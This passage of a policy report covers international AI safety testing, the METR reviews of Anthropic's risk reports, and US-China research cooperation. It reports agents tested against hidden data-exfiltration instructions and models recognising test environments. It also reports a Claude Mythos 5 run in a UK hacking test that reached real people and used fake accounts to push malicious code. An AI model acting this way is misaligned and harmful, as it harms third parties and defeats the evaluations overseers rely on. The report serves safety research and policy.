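A second group, led by Britain, ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking puzzles and a French set of 13,000 prompts. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and reviewed the results with the same software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the pilot.

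### Testing agents

The third exercise, which the Network published to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal, while in others the agent came across a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger while doing innocent work. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that a large commercial model passed 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller open one passed 23%.

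These pass rates are hard to interpret because they depend on both safety and competence. An agent could fail an innocent task just by using a tool badly, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. The smaller model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information, but the Canadian testers suspected that it was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

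The AI graders did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models and tasks had changed, so the two exercises are not strictly comparable, but judging a long series of actions seems harder than judging a single reply.

In the hacking tests, testers from Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office varied one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected scores most. Under the same conditions, the two models solved 57% and 68% of an easier set but 8% and 11% of a harder one. Doubling the amount of text a model could process during a task made almost no difference. Making the models' output more random cut one model's score by about 39% across the range tested and had little effect on the other's.

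Some failures may have been the testers' fault. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file the wrong name, which ruined four of ten attempts. A more capable model might have worked around such problems, but the scores may still understate what these two models could do.

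The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can keep trying will do much better than a model's average score. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not others. If a model succeeds one time in five, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### How much of this concerned catastrophe

Very little of the joint testing concerned catastrophic risks. No exercise tested whether a model could help to make a biological weapon or would try to escape human control. The hacking puzzles came closest, because the same skills could help someone attack a power grid, but a puzzle is far easier than a defended network. The other exercises concerned accuracy, ordinary crime or everyday reliability, as did a later test by South Korea and Singapore of whether agents could carry out common tasks without leaking sensitive data (Singapore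 AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

The institutes said they were studying methods rather than judging the models. Public models and fairly harmless questions suited that purpose because every member could see everything. But the Network's guide leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk: trials of whether AI helps people carry out a task, which are needed for a biological threat model; tests of agents, which matter for cyberattacks; and tests of how a model tends to behave, which matter for loss of control. NAAIMES may address these in later publications.

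Two members, the American and British institutes, have gone further on their own. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological and hacking abilities. This shows that two close allies can test models together if the companies consent. Joint testing would be harder among ten members, and harder still between rival countries.

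### What a joint test of a dangerous ability would need

If the Network wanted to test whether an unreleased model would help an amateur make a virus, its members would need to agree on a threat model, because a government worried about laboratory skills would test for something different from one worried about DNA purchases. They would also need to agree on how to use the result. France's institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, recommends that testers start with the decision at stake and ask which results would change it.

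Testers would then need access to the model. The public version may refuse to answer dangerous questions, so they need a version without safeguards to find out what dangerous information the model can provide. They also need enough time and computing power to find prompts that draw out this information. Most members have no legal power to demand such access from an American company. The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models.

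The questions themselves would be dangerous, because a good test of whether a model can correct a failed step in making a virus contains some of the knowledge that the testers want to keep from terrorists. If the questions leaked, developers might also train on them by accident, which would inflate later scores. Canada's institute suggests that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous questions and successful jailbreaks. Ten institutes could still share the work if each wrote and guarded its own questions and ran them with common software. But translating the questions, as in the earlier exercises, would expose them to more people.

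Human experts would have to check the grading, because the AI graders often accepted answers that gave a warning and then harmful advice. The members would also need enough questions for a reliable score. If 40 questions are a random sample of the relevant skills, a model that can answer half of all such questions will usually score between 35% and 65%. If a government planned to act at 50%, chance would largely determine whether the model reached that threshold.

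Finally, the members would need to agree before the test on a rule about who sees the results. It would have to establish whether the company is told first when its model is found to be dangerous, how soon the other governments must be told, and whether one government may act alone. Without such a rule, a government that finds its own company's model dangerous will be tempted to delay telling the others.

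### What METR could and could not conclude

Companies decide how much outsiders can learn about their models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models, including one it had not released. It also had a fuller internal version. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the report, relying entirely on the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument that models with unintended goals were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

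The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

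Jurkovic and colleagues could find gaps in Anthropic's argument and identify which parts its conclusion depended on, but they could not tell from a document alone whether its evidence was complete. Their reassurance is also short-lived, because it depends on limits that newer models may not have.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from this had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind the wider assessment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found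 most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

The October review was based on limited access and had no redactions. The November assessment was based on far more access, but there was also much more information to withhold. A foreign government reading the November assessment gets a conclusion from people it may not trust. That might be enough to prompt questions, but it is a weak basis for an agreement that requires a state to act once a model crosses a threshold.

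Even so, METR has worked more closely with the leading companies than the Network has in its exercises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. By September, major companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the results useful. METR's experience suggests that the terms of access should also cover what evaluators may share with others, including governments.

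### The American testing framework

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures together work like a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

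In early November, the US government was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, other governments cannot judge what a US decision to allow a model's release means. The model might have passed a demanding test for biological risks, passed an easy one, or never been tested for them.

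Some secrecy is justified, since detailed results can help attackers and rivals. But the United States could disclose the purpose and general method of its tests, as Canada's institute recommends, and tell its partners whether a model has exceeded an agreed limit.

This secrecy affects the Network more than another member's would, because American companies build most of the leading models and the US government is therefore likely to see a dangerous one first. American testers helped lead the first exercise. Their institute did not take part in the third, although the participants used its version of the harder hacking puzzles.

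### Models that recognise a test

A government with full access to a model can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently under test. In the third exercise, agents in the English fraud and leak tests seemed to realise at least seven times that their surroundings were simulated. One invented an identity for an official application, as the task required, and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". A model that knows it is in a test may therefore behave either worse or better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

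According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's hacking safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

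Newer models behaved better, but the company and the institute disagree about why. Better training may explain the improvement, or the models may have detected the evaluation.

More realistic tests would help to settle the question, and Seah and colleagues recommend realistic tools partly so that agents are less likely to notice that they are in a simulation. But the internet access that made the British test realistic also let the model reach real people. Removing that access protects people but gives the model another clue that it is being tested. Testers could instead compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but they would need usage records, which the companies hold.

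## Research that rival states can do together

The governments that test models together are mostly on friendly terms. The United States and China are rivals, and each has reasons to keep the other away from its leading models. They could still do some research together if they chose topics that revealed little either could use against the other.

### Four dangers of helping a rival

Rivals have shared technology before when both benefited. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. Sharing made sense because an accidental explosion could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

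AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. One danger is that the research makes AI more powerful in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Developers use this method to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful. A state that wants to be the only one with such an advance won't want to produce it jointly.

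Cooperation may also help the rival more than it helps one's own side. This risk is usually greater for the state that is ahead, because it has more knowledge to share.

Joint research can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's electricity grid need details of the grid's defenses, which few governments would share with a rival.

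Lastly, a rival can use the project to do harm directly. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way to gain access) in software that both sides will run, or misuse computers that the partners share.

### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for these dangers. Verification covers technical ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, for example on when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

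| Area | Makes AI more powerful generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

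Verification is a suitable subject for rival states to research together because it confirms what somebody has already declared, so the parties can agree in advance what to reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let one another photograph their territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries some security risk, since an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner guards the building.

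Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rival states because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues discuss Chinese attempts to do this but consider them exceptions.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. The partners can also use a computer cluster they buy for safety research to train a model for hacking. Evaluations are risky because testers have to find out the most a model can do, which also teaches them how to get more out of it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and the instruction has since become part of how some reasoning models work.

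The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call preliminary, and cover only the dangers of cooperation, not its benefits. Protocols are safe partly because they add no new knowledge. Two governments that worked only on the areas rated safest would therefore produce many standards but never learn whether a model could help someone make a virus.

The research areas are also broad, so a government has to judge each project separately. Checking whether a model's training data included its test questions, which counts as research on evaluations, is safer to share than verification work that requires detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

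### A safe topic and a hazardous one

Suppose American and Chinese scientists want to check that a company has released the same model that testers examined. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from the model's files. Changing a single number in the files changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the files from the hash. The testers record the hash, and an inspector later computes it again for the model in use.

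The project would suit rival states if they took precautions against sabotage. It would neither advance AI nor help one side more than the other, because hashes don't make a model more capable and both countries already know how to compute them. The scientists could keep company secrets out of it by developing the method on a model that anyone can download. The main danger is that one team might hide a flaw that lets its own country's companies return the right hash for the wrong model. The teams could reduce this danger by publishing the program, paying outsiders to find flaws and letting each government build its own copy.

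A joint test of whether an AI agent could black out an electricity grid would be much more dangerous. The testers would try different instructions and tools until the agent performed as well as it could, and some of what they learned would improve agents for other purposes. The country with the weaker agents would gain the most. A realistic test would need a copy of the grid's control systems, including any unfixed flaws. The visiting scientists would also need the model without its safeguards, and they could take home any attack that worked.

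The two governments should not run that test together, but they could divide the work. Their scientists could agree on a protocol for what a good test includes and how to report the result, and each country could then test its own models on a copy of its own grid. However, each government would have to take the other's word for the result, unless verification research finds a way to check it.

### The Singapore Consensus

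Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on a list of research topics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore in April 2025. A committee of eight scientists, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted the document from the International AI Safety Report and from research plans published by companies and government bodies. The participants commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government institutes. They took part as individuals, so the document does not bind any company or government.

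The Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas and leaves out policy. Risk assessment is about measuring how dangerous a system is. Development is about specifying what a system should do, building it to do that and checking that it does. Control is about monitoring a system after its release and intervening if something goes wrong.

One of the risk assessment projects would be particularly useful to rivals. Song and colleagues want secure facilities where evaluators can test a model without direct access to its parameters, the numbers that make it work, and the developer cannot see which tests they run. These facilities would help with less sensitive tests, where each side mainly worries about theft. They would not make the grid test safe, because the evaluators would still learn how to get the best performance from an agent.

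Song and colleagues argue that competitors share an interest in some of this research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash makes people afraid of flying, whoever built the aircraft. Likewise, a country that finds that a new AI system could help criminals everywhere may benefit from warning others so they can protect themselves. The Consensus makes an exception for methods of bringing out more dangerous abilities, which could be too sensitive to share.

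The comparison with aircraft makers is limited because Boeing and Airbus are not preparing for a possible war with each other, and a report on a faulty door does not help anyone build a faster plane. The argument fits AI best where a safety technique has no other use. The Consensus is not independent support for the four-area ratings, because its idea of shared interests comes from Bucknall and colleagues, and several people, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, contributed to both documents. Its view of cooperation is also somewhat more hopeful, since it lists some risk evaluations among the promising areas.

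A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and accidents have shown that prevention is not enough. The contributors came from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the leading American companies. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

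The new edition warns more urgently about models that anyone can download. It estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones and says a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall it. The document therefore recommends research on filtering dangerous material out of training data and on removing dangerous knowledge from models in a way that later training cannot easily undo.

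This may be the best topic for the United States and China to study together, because each country is safer if the other's developers have better safeguards. Their scientists could experiment on public models, which contain no secrets to steal. They would have to be careful with the dangerous material, because an attacker could use a detailed list of what to filter out as a guide to what to look for.

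In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that research can only achieve so much, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A smaller group of senior scientists has asked for money and rules as well as research. Their meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began at Ditchley Park in 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In their first statement, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they called for a global network of safety research institutions. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

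In recommendations reproduced by Gardels, the scientists at Venice in September 2024 proposed international funds for research on safety and verification, alongside emergency measures. They wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's test results without learning the developer's secrets, and eventually check the claims of other states. Scientists from different countries would develop these methods together and try to break them, because a state is unlikely to trust a method that its rival designed alone.

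The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive their developers. According to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists called for research into systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. They also met senior Chinese officials, as they had in Beijing the year before. The organisers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the scientists' proposals, but enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence that a government will act.

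The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Its main warning, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), was that people with minimal technical capacity would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. The scientists asked states to recognise cyberattacks and biological misuse as shared threats.

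Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) recommends that leading AI countries each build their own capacity to test models for hacking and biological abilities. It proposes cooperation mostly on defence, such as sharing signs of AI-assisted attacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also recommends that developers and researchers publish working methods for filtering training data. Keeping the most sensitive tests at home while cooperating on defence is close to what would follow from the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues.

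Governments do not necessarily share the scientists' priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one of the international meetings of summer 2026, most groups ranked safety first, but governments put building countries' capacity to use AI first.

Gardels compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. In other cases, closer to joint research, governments had their scientists build and test ways to check compliance with a nuclear treaty.

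### Twenty years of listening for explosions

In the 1950s, governments began discussing a ban on nuclear tests, but they feared that a rival would cheat by testing underground. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because governments doubted that seismologists could detect them.

An underground explosion sends out waves much as an earthquake does. Seismologists can locate the source by comparing when the waves reach different stations. They can often also tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. An explosion usually produces weaker waves along the Earth's surface than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the interior. A single country cannot do this well for the whole world, because it needs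 stations close to where other countries might test.

Sweden proposed international cooperation on the problem in March 1976. On 22 July, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). The group was asked to design a system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether the system would be good enough for a test ban. That restriction kept the scientists out of the main political argument. They could go on meeting after talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain on a complete ban broke down in 1980.

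American, Soviet and Chinese experts were among those who contributed national research to the group, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament. The group tested its ideas in three worldwide experiments. In 1984, countries exchanged simple measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. The group told the Conference that they sent these over the network that weather services use to exchange forecasts and observations. In the second experiment, agreed on in 1987 and completed in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves. The third began full operation on 1 January 1995 and worked much like a permanent monitoring system.

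The participating states shared measurements, recordings and methods of analysis, but not their secret monitoring stations. Each state reserved the right to decide whether a suspicious event was a bomb. The international centre would supply evidence without accusing any state, which made it easier for governments to take part.

Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, and the treaty was ready for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring network uses seismic stations and instruments that detect radioactive material and sound waves in air and water. Ringdal (1996) considered the seismic part the most developed and credited this largely to the group's work. He was the group's scientific secretary and so not a neutral judge, but the negotiators did have a working system to build on.

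The experts made the treaty easier to verify but could not overcome governments' reluctance to commit to it. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963, yet the treaty took almost another 30 years. By February 1997, 142 countries had signed it but only two had ratified it, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). It has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The monitoring network operates anyway, and it recorded North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017.

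### Measuring each other's bombs

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

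Much of the argument was about rock. Seismologists convert the magnitude of an explosion into its power, or yield, but the conversion depends on the site. For a yield of *Y* kilotons, these formulas are approximately right:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

An explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, where the harder and colder rock carries seismic waves better. Applying the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts allowed for this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

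To settle the matter, each side let the other measure one of its explosions at the test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test in August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave spread through the rock and crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A more powerful bomb crushes it faster. Both countries also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations, so they could compare the two methods.

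The governments gave each other access to their test sites, information about the local rock and the yields of several earlier explosions, but kept their bomb designs secret. The cable measured what happened in the surrounding rock. Under rules the two sides later agreed, the host could also fit a device that stopped the cable from picking up revealing signals from the bomb itself.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed detailed rules for checking compliance with the 1974 treaty, including by measuring larger tests on site. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, and it took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so there was little left to measure. The experiment probably helped, but relations between the two countries were improving quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much.

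### Why AI is harder to check

The waves from a large underground explosion cross borders, and no government can stop them. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and produces heat, but neither reveals what the model is learning. The trained model is just a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive and can be copied in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The hash in the earlier example could prove that an inspector was looking at the right model, but not that the company had no other model elsewhere.

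The scientists in 1988 also had a single number to measure, the bomb's yield, and a legal limit to compare it with. An AI model has many abilities, and scientists do not agree on how to measure most of the dangerous ones. Unlike the yield of an exploded bomb, a model's abilities may also grow after the test, when someone gives it better instructions, new tools or further training.

Measuring a nuclear explosion did not make the bomb more powerful, but testing an AI model thoroughly can show people how to get more out of it. The nuclear powers also owned everything they measured, while the American government would need the cooperation of private companies, which have their own secrets to protect. Even two companies in the same country can find it difficult to cooperate. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed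 in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Another problem is that a method for checking today's AI models may not work on those of 2028. The Group of Scientific Experts did not face this problem in its 20 years of work on explosions, because their physics stayed the same. Physical things such as chips and data centres are more durable targets for checks, because training the largest models still requires great numbers of them.

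### The case against working with China

Opponents of cooperation point out that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. Someone who believes these accusations will see a joint project as another opportunity for China to steal. Chinese law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, so a Chinese scientist who sincerely promises to keep a secret may be unable to do so.

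The United States has acted on such fears before. Since 2011, Congress has largely barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government, because supporters of the ban feared that China would obtain technology with military uses. China has since built its own space station.

Opponents also doubt that the Chinese government cares enough about catastrophe to keep its side of a bargain. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, offers some support for this. It concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a role in international discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. If so, joint research might slow American developers, who take the warnings seriously, more than Chinese ones.

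Many people in China are suspicious too. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), they find warnings of disaster remote and distinctly Western, and they expect the state to be able to switch off a rogue system. American calls for caution can also look self-serving, because the United States is ahead in AI and restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

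Former American officials reply that talks are useful precisely because China is a rival. Chow reports that they think discussions about safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. But China would gain similar insight into the United States, which is a reason to choose the topics carefully.

There is also evidence that China's concern is more than diplomatic. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of how seriously Chinese leaders took the subject. The conference held its first plenary session on AI safety. According to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control. Such warnings suggest that the leadership has heard the argument, though they are not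 government policy.

Joint research does not require the two governments to trust each other. In 1988 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty whose limit the scientists were trying to measure. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case. It argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should work out together how to check that AI is safe without revealing models or trade secrets, although Dong accepts that politics will affect where states draw the limits.

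Opponents of joint research are right to object to joint tests of unreleased models and to most joint work on hacking and biological weapons. Their objections are much weaker for research on public models that the scientists intend to publish anyway, because it leaves nothing to steal. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common country for Americans' foreign co-authors in the field. The two governments could begin with one public model from each country, let each side's scientists try to fool the other's checking methods, and publish the results.

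## A joint laboratory or a common research fund

States that want to fund AI safety research jointly have to decide where the researchers will work and whose models they will study. Suppose a mathematician in Nairobi has an idea for detecting when an AI model is lying. A common fund would pay her to develop it at her own university. A safety laboratory would hire her and let her try it on companies' models. A building laboratory would train its own advanced models, so she could test the idea during training.

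People use the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, for both kinds of laboratory, although they differ greatly in cost and danger. A laboratory that builds advanced AI needs billions of euros a year and could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### A fund that pays researchers where they are

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research into alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, spent around $12 million on such technical work the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. The Canadian and Australian institutes support it, along with British research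 agencies, charities, investors and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101, helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The 60 projects that won grants came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant was about £450,000. At that rate, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, though some may not have merited funding.

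UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund, which are to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and to stop such actions when systems do attempt them. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Its researchers are building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they are a good reason to publish the grounds for each grant.

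Two other projects come from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters step by step until it performs well, but they cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions they will get. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might help developers steer a model away from simple solutions that have the wrong goal.

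The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research. The fund moved quickly, making its first awards about seven months after its launch, but it has been less good at continuity. In February the government announced a second round for the summer. By August the institute thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It is hard for a research group to plan five years of work around a fund that may not open next year.

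A fund is best suited to research that needs little from AI companies. Mathematicians need time more than computing power, and several of the fund's advisers favour mathematical work. In a statement that UK AISI published, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser calls approaches that seek "provable guarantees" fundamental. For experiments, the fund offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch, as DIGIT reported. It can also pay for the use of commercial models, which lets researchers query a model that is already on sale but not examine its internal workings or study one that the company has not released.

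A common fund is simpler to staff and secure than a joint laboratory. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, subject to background checks, and they stay where they are. UK AISI normally pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their progress. Most of them hold no secrets worth stealing, and academics usually publish their results, so every state can use them. But sixty separate teams cannot do work that requires a hundred engineers on one system. The companies' contributions may be another weakness, since a company might prefer research that supports its own methods. Outside reviewers make it harder for a company to influence a particular grant, but it can still stop contributing if it dislikes the results.

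### A laboratory that studies other people's models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a laboratory, the AI Safety Project, for work that is too large for scattered teams. It would have its own computers and engineers and would study companies' models by agreement. Its size and reputation might also attract talented people who would otherwise work on something else. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it. Other countries would join later, so that developers around the world would take notice of the results.

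Studying a model takes much less computing power than training one. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running those chips for a year takes about 114,000 chip-hours. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint test. The laboratory would need far more than 13 chips, because it would want to run many copies at once and some experiments involve retraining a model, but a group of medium-sized countries could still afford them.

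Getting access to the models is harder. Someone with full access could copy a model's parameters, and someone who sees only its answers can use them to train an imitation. Several contributors to the proposal worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and it takes the companies' fear of theft seriously. It suggests matching access to the task. Researchers who design evaluations or look for ways around safeguards can use the same interface as customers. Those who study what happens inside a model need its parameters, but they may not need the latest model.

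A joint laboratory is more practical now than it was in 2023, because downloadable models are close enough behind the best private ones that it can study the internal workings of a fairly advanced model without asking a company for access. But some dangerous behaviour may appear first in the newest systems. For example, models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, and researchers who worked only on older models might have noticed this late.

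Ho and colleagues also worry that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Researchers who work beside the developers understand the systems better and can help make them safer from the start. Ho and colleagues suggest that some people hold posts in both places. This would help the laboratory and the companies share knowledge, but a researcher with two employers may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses one of them.

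Three years later, no international laboratory of this kind exists. The closest is UK AISI, which has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. Its recruitment shows that a public body can attract such people, but the institute answers only to the British government.

To prevent theft, Ho and colleagues would restrict membership, limit what each researcher can see and review the work internally. Restricting membership conflicts with their hope that the whole world will accept the findings, since a state that cannot send scientists has less reason to trust the findings. The laboratory could reduce this problem by having two sections. Scientists from every member state would work on public models in the larger section. The smaller section would hold company models and admit only researchers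 whom both the company and the host government accepted.

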